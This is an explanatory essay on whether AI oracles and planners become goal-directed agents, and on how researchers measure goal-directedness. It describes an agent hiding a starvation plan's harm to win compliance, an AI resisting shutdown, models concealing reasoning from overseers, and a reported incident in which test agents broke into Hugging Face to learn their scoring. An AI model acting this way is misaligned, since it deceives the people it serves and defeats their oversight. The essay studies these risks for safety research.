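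Yudkowsky was talking about very powerful systems. He assumed that the first people to build one would have to use it to do something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. Rohin Shah, summarising the dialogue in his Alignment Newsletter, traced part of Yudkowsky's pessimism to this requirement, because the AI has to produce high-impact plans and such plans are "consequentialist" whether or not the AI is.

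Yudkowsky described this kind of problem abstractly. A system searches for inputs to one function, which computes their results, and a second function scores those results. In the epidemic example, the inputs are plans, the results are forecasts, and the score measures how well the epidemic ends. This description fits the planning oracle and the agent equally well.

*Practically a Book Review* (Alexander, 2022) quotes a debate in which Ngo imagined a system that receives a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. The situation could be hypothetical. Alexander explains that such a system would plan how to defeat the fictional Voldemort in the same way that it would plan how to end world hunger. Ngo thought that this differed from a system that pursues a goal in its own situation.

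Yudkowsky accepted that the design was coherent and that it would be noticeably less dangerous, "though still dangerous". He argued that training might fail to produce a system that cared only about hypothetical situations. Even if it succeeded, a plan that would kill the system's operators in a hypothetical situation might also kill them in the real one. He asked his audience to imagine giving the safe-looking planner, unchanged, the actual world as its hypothetical. He concluded that the danger came from "the structure of planning" and not from caring about reality.

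Ngo then suggested keeping only the broad outlines of the plans. He thought of a plan as having one component that cooperates with the people who carry it out and another that works against them. He didn't think anyone could separate the two, but he thought the cooperative component might be much larger in some cases. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only the good parts.

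Nate Soares, who moderated, said many readers would object that the planner only describes plans, while the agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this is a real difference, but said the planner is only "one line of outer shell command" away from being an agent and is therefore likely to be dangerous in many of the same ways.

Yudkowsky is right that turning a planner into an agent takes only a small change, since a short script that carries out the top-ranked plan is enough. But someone or something still has to add that script. Alexander remarks that the planner isn't trying to add it, which makes the situation less bad than many others involving superintelligent AI. He takes Yudkowsky's fear to be that training could connect planning to action by accident, since it keeps whatever earns more reward. That claim about how training works needs its own evidence.

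### The paperclip script

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) tries to show that a system can be dangerous even if it has no goals and doesn't plan in the sense Yudkowsky described. The essay tells a story about a language model with better intuition than any human. The model remembers nothing from one run to the next, can think coherently for the equivalent of about ten seconds, and has no conception of itself as a particular machine.

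A user asks the model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model prints a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to implement each idea, and runs the code.

The model can give this answer without a hidden motive if it recognises that language models can write simple programs and that a program which tries many ideas would probably obtain more paperclips. In the story, the user reads the program and decides against running it.

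Veedrac then considers other possible outcomes. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. Or one run of the model might have detected that the many runs were badly coordinated and written code to fix this. Another might have stored all the runs' results in a database and shut down the duplicates. In this last scenario, the growing collection of programs around the model becomes an agent that pursues paperclips without limit, even though the model itself is no more capable than before.

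In the essay, restrictions on the model don't help much. If the user forbids it to call itself, it recommends calling a different model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, it helps invent self-replicating nanotechnology, after which a short message to the machines could kill everyone. If the user sticks to existing technology, the model's advice greatly improves computers, and somebody else uses them to build a dangerous AI. Veedrac concludes that being extremely good at general tasks makes dangerous things achievable, and that agents are only the most accessible way to make the danger real.

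Veedrac distinguishes this view from Yudkowsky's because the model doesn't search through possible futures when it answers. The search happened during training, which made the model good at producing answers that work. If the argument is correct, a designer can't avoid the problem by leaving out an explicit planner.

The story shows that an answer can be harmful without a harmful motive, but it gives no evidence about how often this would happen. The paperclip disaster depends on hastily written code succeeding many times in a row, and Veedrac admits that errors could have stopped it early. The later cases aren't specific to AI, since a human engineer who greatly improved computers would also make it easier for others to build dangerous systems. Veedrac makes a similar comparison with human history, in which people came close to nuclear annihilation and engineered viruses while mostly pursuing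 other aims.

Others attribute more of the danger to agency. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* called the idea that agency is "orthogonal to optimization power" clearly false under any reasonable definition of the terms. *Agents are dangerous*, an article on agent foundations, accepts that optimisation can be dangerous but argues that agents are more so, because an agent with general-purpose search can optimise anything its world model covers and can give itself more power to optimise.

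Veedrac's own story partly supports them. The user easily avoids running the program, and Veedrac remarks that this would not be easy if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it.

### Ngo's case for weaker and narrower search

Even a strong search is fairly harmless if it produces only harmless kinds of results. For example, an extremely precise measurement is still only a number on paper. Ngo's replies to Yudkowsky mostly concern searches limited in similar ways, by subject, by duration or by how closely they resemble the way people pursue goals.

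The history of AI gives him some support. Ngo begins *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* by observing that AI has met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people expected to need. Alexander recalls that in 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat the best human players would also be able to give up chess for philosophy. Programs have since beaten the best players, but they still only play chess. They plan several moves ahead and pursue subgoals such as capturing a queen, but all their plans are about the board.

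Yudkowsky doubted that more general abilities would stay within such limits. He said that nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well but leave it unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. In his view, solving hard problems and gaining power over the world also have a lot in common. Humans evolved while chipping stone handaxes and dealing with other humans, and the same brains can prove theorems.

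Ngo suggested theorem-proving as a test case. He expected that an AI could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and that a machine would also need something to direct its search. But he thought an outer framework like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, might direct the search without the system having to reflect on itself. He said it would "plausibly be much easier" to build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that is not an agent.

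This concession is important because such a prover would search very hard. Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that he knew of no list of theorems whose proofs would save the world.

Science is harder to contain. Yudkowsky gave three reasons:

- People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.
- The machine has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model that world.
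- It may have to design experiments, which means searching for arrangements that have particular effects.

Ngo regarded modelling the world as a matter of degree. A file of results from the Large Hadron Collider is very different from what someone sees and hears while controlling a body. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI which only analysed data it had no part in producing would be "maybe less dangerous than active science". But he did not accept that an AI could safely have just a little ability to reason about its effects on the world, because of the machinery that even a little would require. He compared this to asking for a single mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century, which would not have been much easier to supply than a vast number of them.

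Ngo also proposed limits on time. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It would reason well over that period but lose track of its purpose after a week or a month, much as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, lost coherence in long texts. This limit might arise automatically if a long attention span brought no benefit in training. Yudkowsky considered such limits a sensible but unreliable precaution. He recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. A system can also get around a short memory if its earlier actions have changed the data it reads.

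Ngo's last argument was that human ambition has special causes. People pursue goals because of emotions and rewards that evolution built into them, and their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment rather than solve mathematics problems. A mind without that history might understand the world as well as a human does and still answer questions fairly safely. He added that evolution had hardly optimised human brains for science, so it should be much easier to build a scientist of Einstein's ability than a conqueror of the same ability.

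Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought an AI of modest human ability, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo offered the visual cortex as an example of impressive cognition that recognises patterns and doesn't search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky replied that no animal consists entirely of a visual cortex.

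Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo could settle how much of the reasoning needed for useful science is also reasoning for gaining power. Yudkowsky said he couldn't convey the common structure he saw without exercises he had not yet worked out. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a summary of the debates, Ngo still thought consequentialism applies to real systems less neatly than Yudkowsky believed. The concession about theorem-provers shows that strong search doesn't always need an agent. Their arguments don't settle whether a task like designing a vaccine and organising its production needs one.

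### A harmful plan and a reason to hide the harm

A planner that is clearly not an agent can still print a terrible plan. Suppose the planning oracle scores plans for ending the epidemic only by whether infections stop. Plan C is to seal off every infected town and let no food in. If people follow it, infections stop with probability 0.95, so its if-followed score is higher than plan A's 0.9, and the oracle prints plan C. The oracle doesn't forecast how readers will react and has no preference about whether they follow the plan.

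An agent that scores plans by what happens if it prints them would treat plan C differently. If the text makes clear that the towns will starve, people might follow it with probability 0.05. The if-printed score is then less than 0.05, and the agent would rather print plan B. But if the agent could word plan C so that nobody noticed the part about food, and people would then follow it with probability 0.8, the score would rise to 0.76. That is the highest score of any plan so far, so the agent would have a reason to deceive.

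The planning oracle gives both wordings of plan C the same score, so the scoring doesn't favor either hiding the starvation or mentioning it. People would have to ask what the plan does to the food supply, or add food to the criterion and run the search again. With a DNA sequence or the design of a tiny machine, they might not know what to ask, and they could miss the harm even though it wasn't deliberately hidden.

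Yudkowsky and Veedrac give good reasons to expect harmful plans from a powerful planner, but a harmful plan does not show that the planner is an agent. If the only problem is a bad criterion for choosing plans, people can compare several plans, question the machine about side effects and refuse to act, and the machine will not resist. An agent calls for different precautions because its forecasts include these checks, and it may word its answers to get past them.

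In principle, we can tell these machines apart by changing how likely people are to obey. Suppose the only options are plans A and B in their original wording, and officials commit to following whatever the machine prints. The agent switches from B to A, because A now has an if-printed score of 0.9 and B has 0.6. The planning oracle prints A both before and after the commitment. This test works only if the machine predicts that the officials will keep their commitment, and an agent that inferred that it might be under test could print A both times.

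## Long tasks, persistence and how goal-directedness is measured

Nobody could run a vaccination campaign from a plan printed all at once, as the planning oracle's is, because trials give unexpected results, factories close and the virus mutates. Someone has to notice each surprise and choose the next step so that the campaign still ends the epidemic. A machine that did this well for months would be steering reliably towards an outcome despite obstacles, so it would want that outcome in the behavioural sense.

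### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, who moderated the debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo, argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that being able to finish long tasks and wanting things are "more-or-less the same fact". He was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares pointed out that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects. He said it would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise", if AI began to succeed at those tasks without also showing more wants.

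He reasons that the world is large and mostly out of sight, and that it keeps disrupting plans. A system that switches to something new whenever it meets an obstacle won't reach its original target. To reach that target, a system has to understand what went wrong, find a way round and turn back towards it.

Soares makes no claim about what happens inside such a system. Borrowing an example from Yudkowsky, he says nobody would call a blender eager to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree. For example, a chess program that wins however its opponent moves already steers the board towards checkmate.

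In an earlier comment, which a reader quoted under the post, Soares argued that an oracle could not avoid all this by planning for every surprise in advance. If a research project consists of 20 experiments in a row, each with 10 possible results, a complete plan has to cover 10²⁰ possible series of results. A scientist may also need to rethink the underlying theory after a strange result, so the plan would have to include that rethinking for countless results that never occur.

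Soares concluded that an oracle asked for such a plan has few options. It can fail to find a plan, print one that tells people to run a reasoning machine during the project, or ask people to keep sending it observations and to carry out one step at a time, even when they can't see the point of the step. In his view, people then have to make safe whichever machine reasons during the project, and calling it an oracle only makes them less worried about it.

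He also claimed that the system need not want the outcome it was trained or asked to produce, though he admitted he supported this claim even less. Evolution selected humans for having many descendants, but humans came to want things such as good meals and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control. An AI with similarly misplaced wants would be very good at removing obstacles, including people who tried to shut it down.

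### Can the persistence be somewhere else?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares had overstated the link. If a machine is good at saying which action would produce the most of some quantity X, Christiano suggested asking it the same question about a different quantity, Y. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at predicting the results of actions. People can then change what it "wants" by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people can't control or test for.

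Christiano accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "wanting". In the weak sense, a language model already has wants if it suggests ways around obstacles when asked. In the strong sense, it would have its own aims that persist over time. Christiano expected more powerful systems to be more likely to have wants, particularly for reward or things that usually accompany it. But he thought this came with general competence, and he saw no compelling argument linking it to long tasks in particular. He also asked Soares to name a task that AI could not do until it wanted things.

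A commenter who agreed with Christiano said that people can plan how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. A defender of Soares replied that the question was whether someone could make such a plan without wanting anything at all. A person would still have some reason to make the plan, such as winning an argument. Likewise, a machine that answers hard and varied questions might have goals other than the one in the prompt. This is a fair reading of Soares, but the analogy assumes what is in dispute, since people have goals before anyone asks them anything.

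Another commenter proposed splitting a long task into many short ones. Each hour, a script could prompt a model with the state of the vaccination campaign and a request for the best next action. The model would answer and stop, and the script would carry out the action. The arrangement would persist for months, though no single run of the model would need to. The commenter compared the model to an employee who thinks only about today's work under a manager who thinks about next year's.

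People could train the model in the same way, for example by rating its actions after each hour of a six-month project according to how promising they looked. The commenter thought that such a model would be much more likely to aim at actions that please the rater than at the distant result. It might perform worse than a model trained on final results, but the commenter was unsure by how much.

Someone else replied that the model and the script, taken together, would still behave as if they wanted something. That is true, but it concerns the script and not the model. People can read the script, pause it or rewrite its instruction, which they could not do with an aim hidden in the model. The harder question is whether hourly answers could be good enough. If each answer has to fit a subtle strategy for the next six months, the model must either work out that strategy again every hour or write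 down the plan in notes that the script passes to the next run.

Design tasks also differ from steering tasks. A machine designing a vaccine mostly has to cope with failed simulations and bad ideas, which it can address with more computation, while a machine running a vaccination campaign has to cope with strikes and shortages, which it can address only by changing what people do. A commenter made the related point that a system that can explain how to solve a problem won't necessarily solve it if doing so gets in the way of explaining. Soares's argument is strong for steering, where success means keeping the world on course, but for design it shows only that the machine must keep returning to the search for an answer. The two kinds of task overlap when a design depends on experiments with unpredictable results, although people could run the experiments and report back.

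Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, largely agreed with Soares but separated two questions. The first is whether systems that succeed at long tasks will have wants. He thought language models with suitable prompts and scaffolds already had them to some degree. The second is whether people will be able to see and choose those wants. If the prompt sets the target and the model writes out its reasoning honestly, people could notice a plot before the system carries it out. Kokotajlo thought this would be very good news if it lasted, but he agreed that large amounts of reinforcement learning might end it. He was studying what would happen if models learned to conceal their plans in euphemisms.

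A later review of the post, printed below it, called its main insight important but far from new. Investors complain that AI can't yet run a company by itself, and safety researchers are relieved that it doesn't pursue long-term goals, but both are making the same observation. The reviewer listed three ways in which Soares's claim could be true without leading to disaster. An AI might want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish the task. It might be built to persist at tasks without ever resisting people. Or people might keep humans in the loop and not build systems that finish long tasks alone, as with oracle AI, the reviewer's example.

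### Longer tasks and observed persistence

AI systems have become much better at long tasks since 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a system's time horizon, the length of task it completes about half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled human would need, not the time the system runs. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, the horizon on a set of software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. It had risen from seconds to about sixteen hours by May 2026.

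METR warned that month, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above sixteen hours. The measurements also don't settle the disagreement between Soares and Christiano. As Levine notes, a time horizon comes from observing a system's performance and doesn't define a goal or a belief. A task can take a person sixteen hours because it keeps going wrong or because it has hundreds of easy steps, and only the first kind requires much correction back towards a target. The horizon also measures the model together with the testers' scaffold, so it can't show which of them supplies the persistence.

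An accident in July 2026 gave more direct evidence of persistence. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and METR concluded in August that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Levine adds that hundreds of agents picked up the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, and that no human had given it to them.

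This incident fits Soares's picture better than Christiano's. The agents went past a barrier to reach something nobody had asked for, so the humans' instructions had not fully determined their target. The incident also weakens one of Kokotajlo's hopes, and Levine reports a difficulty for the other, since newer models can increasingly reason without writing their steps down. But one incident can't show how often such wants accompany success at long tasks. The agents also had tools and were working on a problem that rewarded breaking into things. A model that receives a question, prints an answer and stops is in a different situation, even if its weights are the same. Finding out whether it has goals requires measuring more than its success.

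### Changing what a system's actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system whose policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, would be different if its actions had different effects. A person driving a car meets this definition, because they would turn the wheel the other way if they learned that the steering was reversed. A falling stone does not, because it would take the same path whatever it was going to land on.

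Levine applies a test of this kind to a thermostat. If someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat still switches the output on when the room gets cold. The room then gets colder, so the output stays on. The thermostat steers towards a temperature only while a heater is attached. To keep succeeding after such changes, a system would need to keep track of what its outputs do.

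The result depends on what we count as the system. If a manufacturer planned to sell thermostats for air conditioners, its engineers would reverse the switch. The engineers and thermostat together would adapt, although the thermostat alone would not. Training raises the same issue, because a network trained in a world where its actions had different effects might learn a different policy. So for the vaccine machine, we have to ask separately whether the finished machine adapts while it runs and whether the process that built it would have adapted.

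The previous section ended with a test of this kind, in which officials commit to following whatever the machine prints. The agent chooses a different plan when the effects of printing change, but the planning oracle doesn't.

According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the method of *Discovering Agents* has two practical drawbacks. It sorts systems into agents and non-agents without measuring how strongly they pursue their goals, and it requires someone to decide by hand which variables describe events in the world and which describe the mechanisms that produce them.

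### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues developed maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how much ascribing a goal to a system helps us predict what the system does. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps with prediction.

The calculation begins with a choice of decisions to study and a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For every level of success that is possible under that utility function, one finds the policy that reaches the level while being as random as possible in other respects. These policies represent pursuers of the goal with every degree of skill, and their randomness avoids further assumptions about them. One then takes whichever of them best predicts the system's real behaviour and compares its predictions with pure guessing:

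MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

π′ is one of the random-as-possible policies, d is the option the system chose, s is the information it had, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the logarithms are natural.

A mouse is in a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move averages 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A guesser who gives each direction probability 0.5 averages −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision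 between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score zero.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for anything the system can't affect. Longer tasks allow higher scores, because each further decision can provide more evidence of a goal. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

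MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to cross from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it a square off course. As they increased the share of moves the agent made at random from 10% to 90%, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, using the best possible policy each time. The score for reaching the goal region fell, because a larger region is easier to reach by accident. The score stayed higher when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its moves better than its actual goal did.

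The choice of variables matters even more for language models. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the highest possible score if its outputs are counted as its goal. The researchers therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it prints would not be very insightful, so one has to measure it towards something the text affects.

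MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some set of intermediate events, and those events also account for every other link between its decisions and the outcome, then it scores at least as high on goal-directedness towards the events as towards the outcome. For an oracle, the natural intermediate events to test are its readers' reactions. An oracle that steered the epidemic through its readers would also have to look goal-directed towards their reactions, so testers wouldn't have to wait for the epidemic to end.

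The reverse inference fails, however, because an accurate oracle can get the same score as an agent that uses accuracy to get what it wants. Suppose readers ask an oracle which of two recipes works and always make the one it names, which is the right one 80% of the time. Measured against the outcome "readers make the working recipe", the oracle scores 0.19, the same as the mouse. An agent that wants the epidemic to end and is right equally often also scores 0.19.

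### How much of its ability a model uses

If one system outperforms another, it may be more able or it may be trying harder. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

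Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 17, and the model's towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A less capable model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

To estimate what each model could do, the researchers tested the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model had to find the tallest blocks among three, four or five by taking noisy measurements. In a separate test, it only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate how tall a tower the model would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, or build such towers while some of their actions went wrong and passages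 from Wikipedia interrupted them. Another task combined all of these.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

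The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the order did not simply follow their ability. GPT-4o, for instance, was excellent at building a tower from instructions, but no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. The researchers also asked the models to stack 15 blocks and made the tower fall along the way, so that a model could give up or start again. Models that ranked higher on the other tasks rebuilt the tower more readily, except for the Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but the encouragement did not bring it close to full use of its abilities.

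The falling tower tests almost exactly what Soares meant by persistence. The results show that models can differ in persistence for reasons other than ability, which counts against treating ability and wanting as one fact. But the tasks were tiny compared with the engineering projects in his examples. The models also dated from early 2025, and METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour, so the results may not apply to systems that complete sixteen-hour tasks.

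The method is also limited for oracles because Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that a model may have other aims from training, such as keeping its answers short, which could explain why it stopped measuring. An oracle could score 1 for answering the question and still have a goal of its own that the test did not cover. It could also score low because it made little effort, which would not show whether it was safe.

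### Comparing behaviour with an internal map

A system can also fail to reach a target because it has false beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with publicly available weights. The model received a maze as text and chose one move at a time towards a goal square.

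The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide, and some had more walls than others. The model chose the best move less often in mazes that were larger or had more walls. When the researchers rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, they found no significant difference in the model's performance. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

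The model also handled intermediate goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt did not always override this. This is a small example of what Christiano's reply leaves out, since the prompt determined most but not all of the model's behaviour.

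Next, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the larger model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but even in the largest mazes they placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average. Another probe could partly predict the model's next few moves.

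On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. The researchers take this to mean that many failures came from a poor internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed map, at about 87% against 82.5%. The researchers could change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity only when they altered all the layers at once, so they did not establish that the model uses the map in the way the probe reads it.

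For an oracle, the method could show whether a wrong answer came from a mistaken belief. It would be more useful to find that, even when a question doesn't require it, the oracle represents how readers will react. That still would not show that the oracle chooses its answers to produce those reactions.

### Is there a fact to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a high score shows only that a particular formal model fits a system well, and an observer using a different model could reach a different conclusion.

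A mouse that runs down a corridor towards a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese only if it can eat it now, or still want it if it could eat it only tomorrow. All of these goals might lead to the same run. A second mouse makes the goals harder to infer, because each mouse may act on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. A mouse may also be looking for something yellow without knowing that it is cheese, in which case its goal depends partly on facts outside its head.

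They think looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They propose that researchers instead run realistic simulations with several agents and watch how behaviour develops.

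The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim. The networks just sorted points into two groups, so they had no environment in which to pursue an outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that the failure might be due to the program that read the numbers. Their argument about the mouse is stronger, and the measurements from the simulated world with the cliff support it, because a narrower goal fitted the agent's behaviour better than its true one. Levine similarly mentions a general result that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both what a system believes and what it wants, because many combinations of beliefs and goals produce the same actions.

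MacDermott and colleagues would accept part of this. They describe their score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a goal, and warn that a low score doesn't rule a goal out. But to decide how to treat an oracle, people need to know whether its answers would change if readers reacted to them differently. They don't need the one correct description of its goal, because observers who disagree about the meaning of "goal" can still agree on whether the answers would change.

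To run such a test with the two recipes, suppose the officials now always make the recipe that the machine does not name, and the machine knows this. An agent that wants the epidemic to end would name the recipe that fails. An oracle that only reports which recipe works would still name the one that works, even though the result would be a disaster. The two machines had the same score of 0.19 under ordinary conditions, but they would give different answers after this change.

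The test needs a question like this one, whose correct answer doesn't depend on how readers react. If the machine changes its answer when only the reaction has changed, that is good evidence that it chooses answers for their effects. An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the machine may disbelieve the testers or recognise the test, as with the officials' commitment to follow the printed plan. It may also have a goal that the choice of recipe doesn't affect, such as getting more servers. Testers can vary more reactions and questions, but they can't test for every goal it might have. Behavioural tests can therefore show that an oracle has a goal, but not that it has none.

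## What theorems say about the inside of a competent system

Behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers think to try. A theorem could cover every situation if it showed that any system that behaves in a certain way must be built in a certain way. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant an architecture with something like a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. If the answer were yes, we could infer that a machine contains an agent just by watching what it achieves.

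Nobody has proved such a theorem. *Agent structure problem*, an article on agent foundations, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture". Researchers have proved several related theorems, but most show that a competent system must contain information about the world, which is different from a goal.

### Lookup tables and wasps

Lookup tables are a counterexample to the plain form of the claim. Suppose a machine receives one yes-or-no reading about an epidemic each day and orders one measure in response. By day 100 it could have seen any of 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) series of readings. A table with an entry for each series could give the same order that day as the best possible planner. The table would contain no forecasts and no goal, since the machine would only find the row for the series it had seen and print the order listed there.

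A computer writing a billion entries per second would need about 40 trillion years to build this table. The table still refutes the claim about what behaviour implies, because a counterexample doesn't have to be practical to build.

Garrabrant replied that the table might not be a real counterexample, because filling it in may require an agent. A short program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid this problem, since someone would have to pick out the good one. He therefore proposed that if a program behaves like an agent, there is an agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

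The longer claim is more plausible, but it tells us less about an oracle. If an agent filled in a table of answers and chose each one for its effect on readers, the table would give manipulative answers but have no goals of its own. It could not respond to an event its maker had left out, or come up with a new way to stop people from switching it off. As in Yudkowsky's example of the watch, the finished product need not contain its maker's goals.

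The longer claim also risks becoming trivial. The Sphex wasp repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. We could say that the wasp is not an agent, or that it is part of a larger agent whose search took place over generations of wasps. If "world model" can mean anything that carries information about the environment, and "search" can mean any process that yields information about outcomes, then every system that reliably gets a specific result has both. The claim is then true, but it no longer distinguishes an agent from a wasp or a thermostat. Garrabrant wanted his definition to include evolution, but suggested that evolution alone might not produce much more than Sphex-like behaviour unless it produced another optimiser inside the animal.

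A useful theorem needs to define agent-like behaviour and agent-like architecture independently of each other. If agent-like behaviour were defined as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, the claim would be circular. Garrabrant saw a possible obstacle in Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. He thought a claim about probabilities might avoid this problem.

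### An attempt to state the problem precisely

John Wentworth took up the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), focusing on systems that steer far-away parts of the world, and offered a bounty for progress. In early 2024 Alex Altair led a team of six that tried to state the question mathematically. They did not find a theorem, but *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes what one might look like.

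Altair uses "policy" for any system that receives observations and produces actions, whether or not it is an agent. An agent is a policy with a world model, a planning module and a representation of values, which between them do the modelling, forecasting and choosing in Arbital's five-step loop. The proposal is then to filter a large collection of policies:

1. Run every policy in every environment of some class for a set time.
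2. Discard the policies that perform below a certain level.
3. Discard the policies whose descriptions are longer than a certain limit.

Altair expects the remaining policies to have more agent structure as the running time gets longer, the required performance gets higher and the length limit gets shorter.

The environments have to be varied because a simple trick can succeed in a narrow class. If every environment is a maze with no loops, a policy that follows the left wall always gets out without a map. The length limit rules out lookup tables, since a table needs a row for every series of observations. Adding environments for which a table has no rows would also rule it out.

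If the limit is too short, however, it excludes everything, because a ten-line program is limited in what it can do. Altair therefore never sets the limit below the length of a policy that really is an agent. This assumes we already know what such a policy would look like.

The ideal result would be a formula that calculates the least agent structure a neural network could have from its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it performed. Altair says the idea is not yet a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined. In particular, nobody has said how to measure a degree of agent structure. He would be just as excited by a disproof, which would be a policy that performs robustly well without being anything like an agent.

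Even the finished theorem might not apply to an oracle. Altair measures performance by the states that the environment passes through, which suits a machine that runs a vaccination campaign. If we score an oracle only on whether its answers are correct, we have to treat correctness as the state it steers towards. The "values" we infer from the theorem would then be a preference for correct answers. That preference could be harmless and only direct the machine's own calculations, or it could be a desire to make its answers come true.

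### The good regulator theorem

People often cite a much older result as proof that competent systems need models. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which respond to a changing system to keep some outcome steady. They called a regulator successful if it minimized the entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures how spread out the possible outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

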